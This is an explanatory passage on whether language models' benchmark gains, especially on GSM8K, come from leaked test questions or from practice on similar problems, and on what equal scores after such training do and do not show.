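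The researchers argue that practice matters more than leaked questions. Their best evidence comes from two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag. Newer models had no clear advantage when they chose the most probable ending, but gained 11 to 12 points when the same questions appeared as lettered multiple choice. Memorized questions would probably have helped in both formats, whereas practice with multiple choice would help only in the second.

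They did no equivalent test for GSM8K, so leaks could still explain part of the 19.1 points. The shared practice could have removed an advantage from leaks as well as one from targeted training, because Schaeffer and colleagues found that training on similar problems can make models forget leaked solutions.

Equal GSM8K scores after practice also don't guarantee equal ability on other problems. Part of the practice data came from MetaMathQA, which was used to train MetaMath-13B, a model that scored far lower on simple variants of MATH training problems than on the originals. Models with different general abilities could score equally on GSM8K by learning its style from such data.

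The study couldn't include GPT-4 or Claude, because it needed models with known amounts of training data that the researchers could train further. Even so, training on similar problems clearly affects the comparison between GPT-4 and Llama-2-7b. GPT-4's training data included some of GSM8K's official training problems, and training on Li and colleagues' synthetic examples brought Llama-2-7b within 9.4 points of GPT-4's score. Much of the original 76-point gap on GSM8K can therefore disappear without any change in model size. It is less certain that such training closes the gap on other problems, since training on GSM8K's own problems raised Gemma2-27B's score on the test while its accuracy on chained pairs eventually fell.
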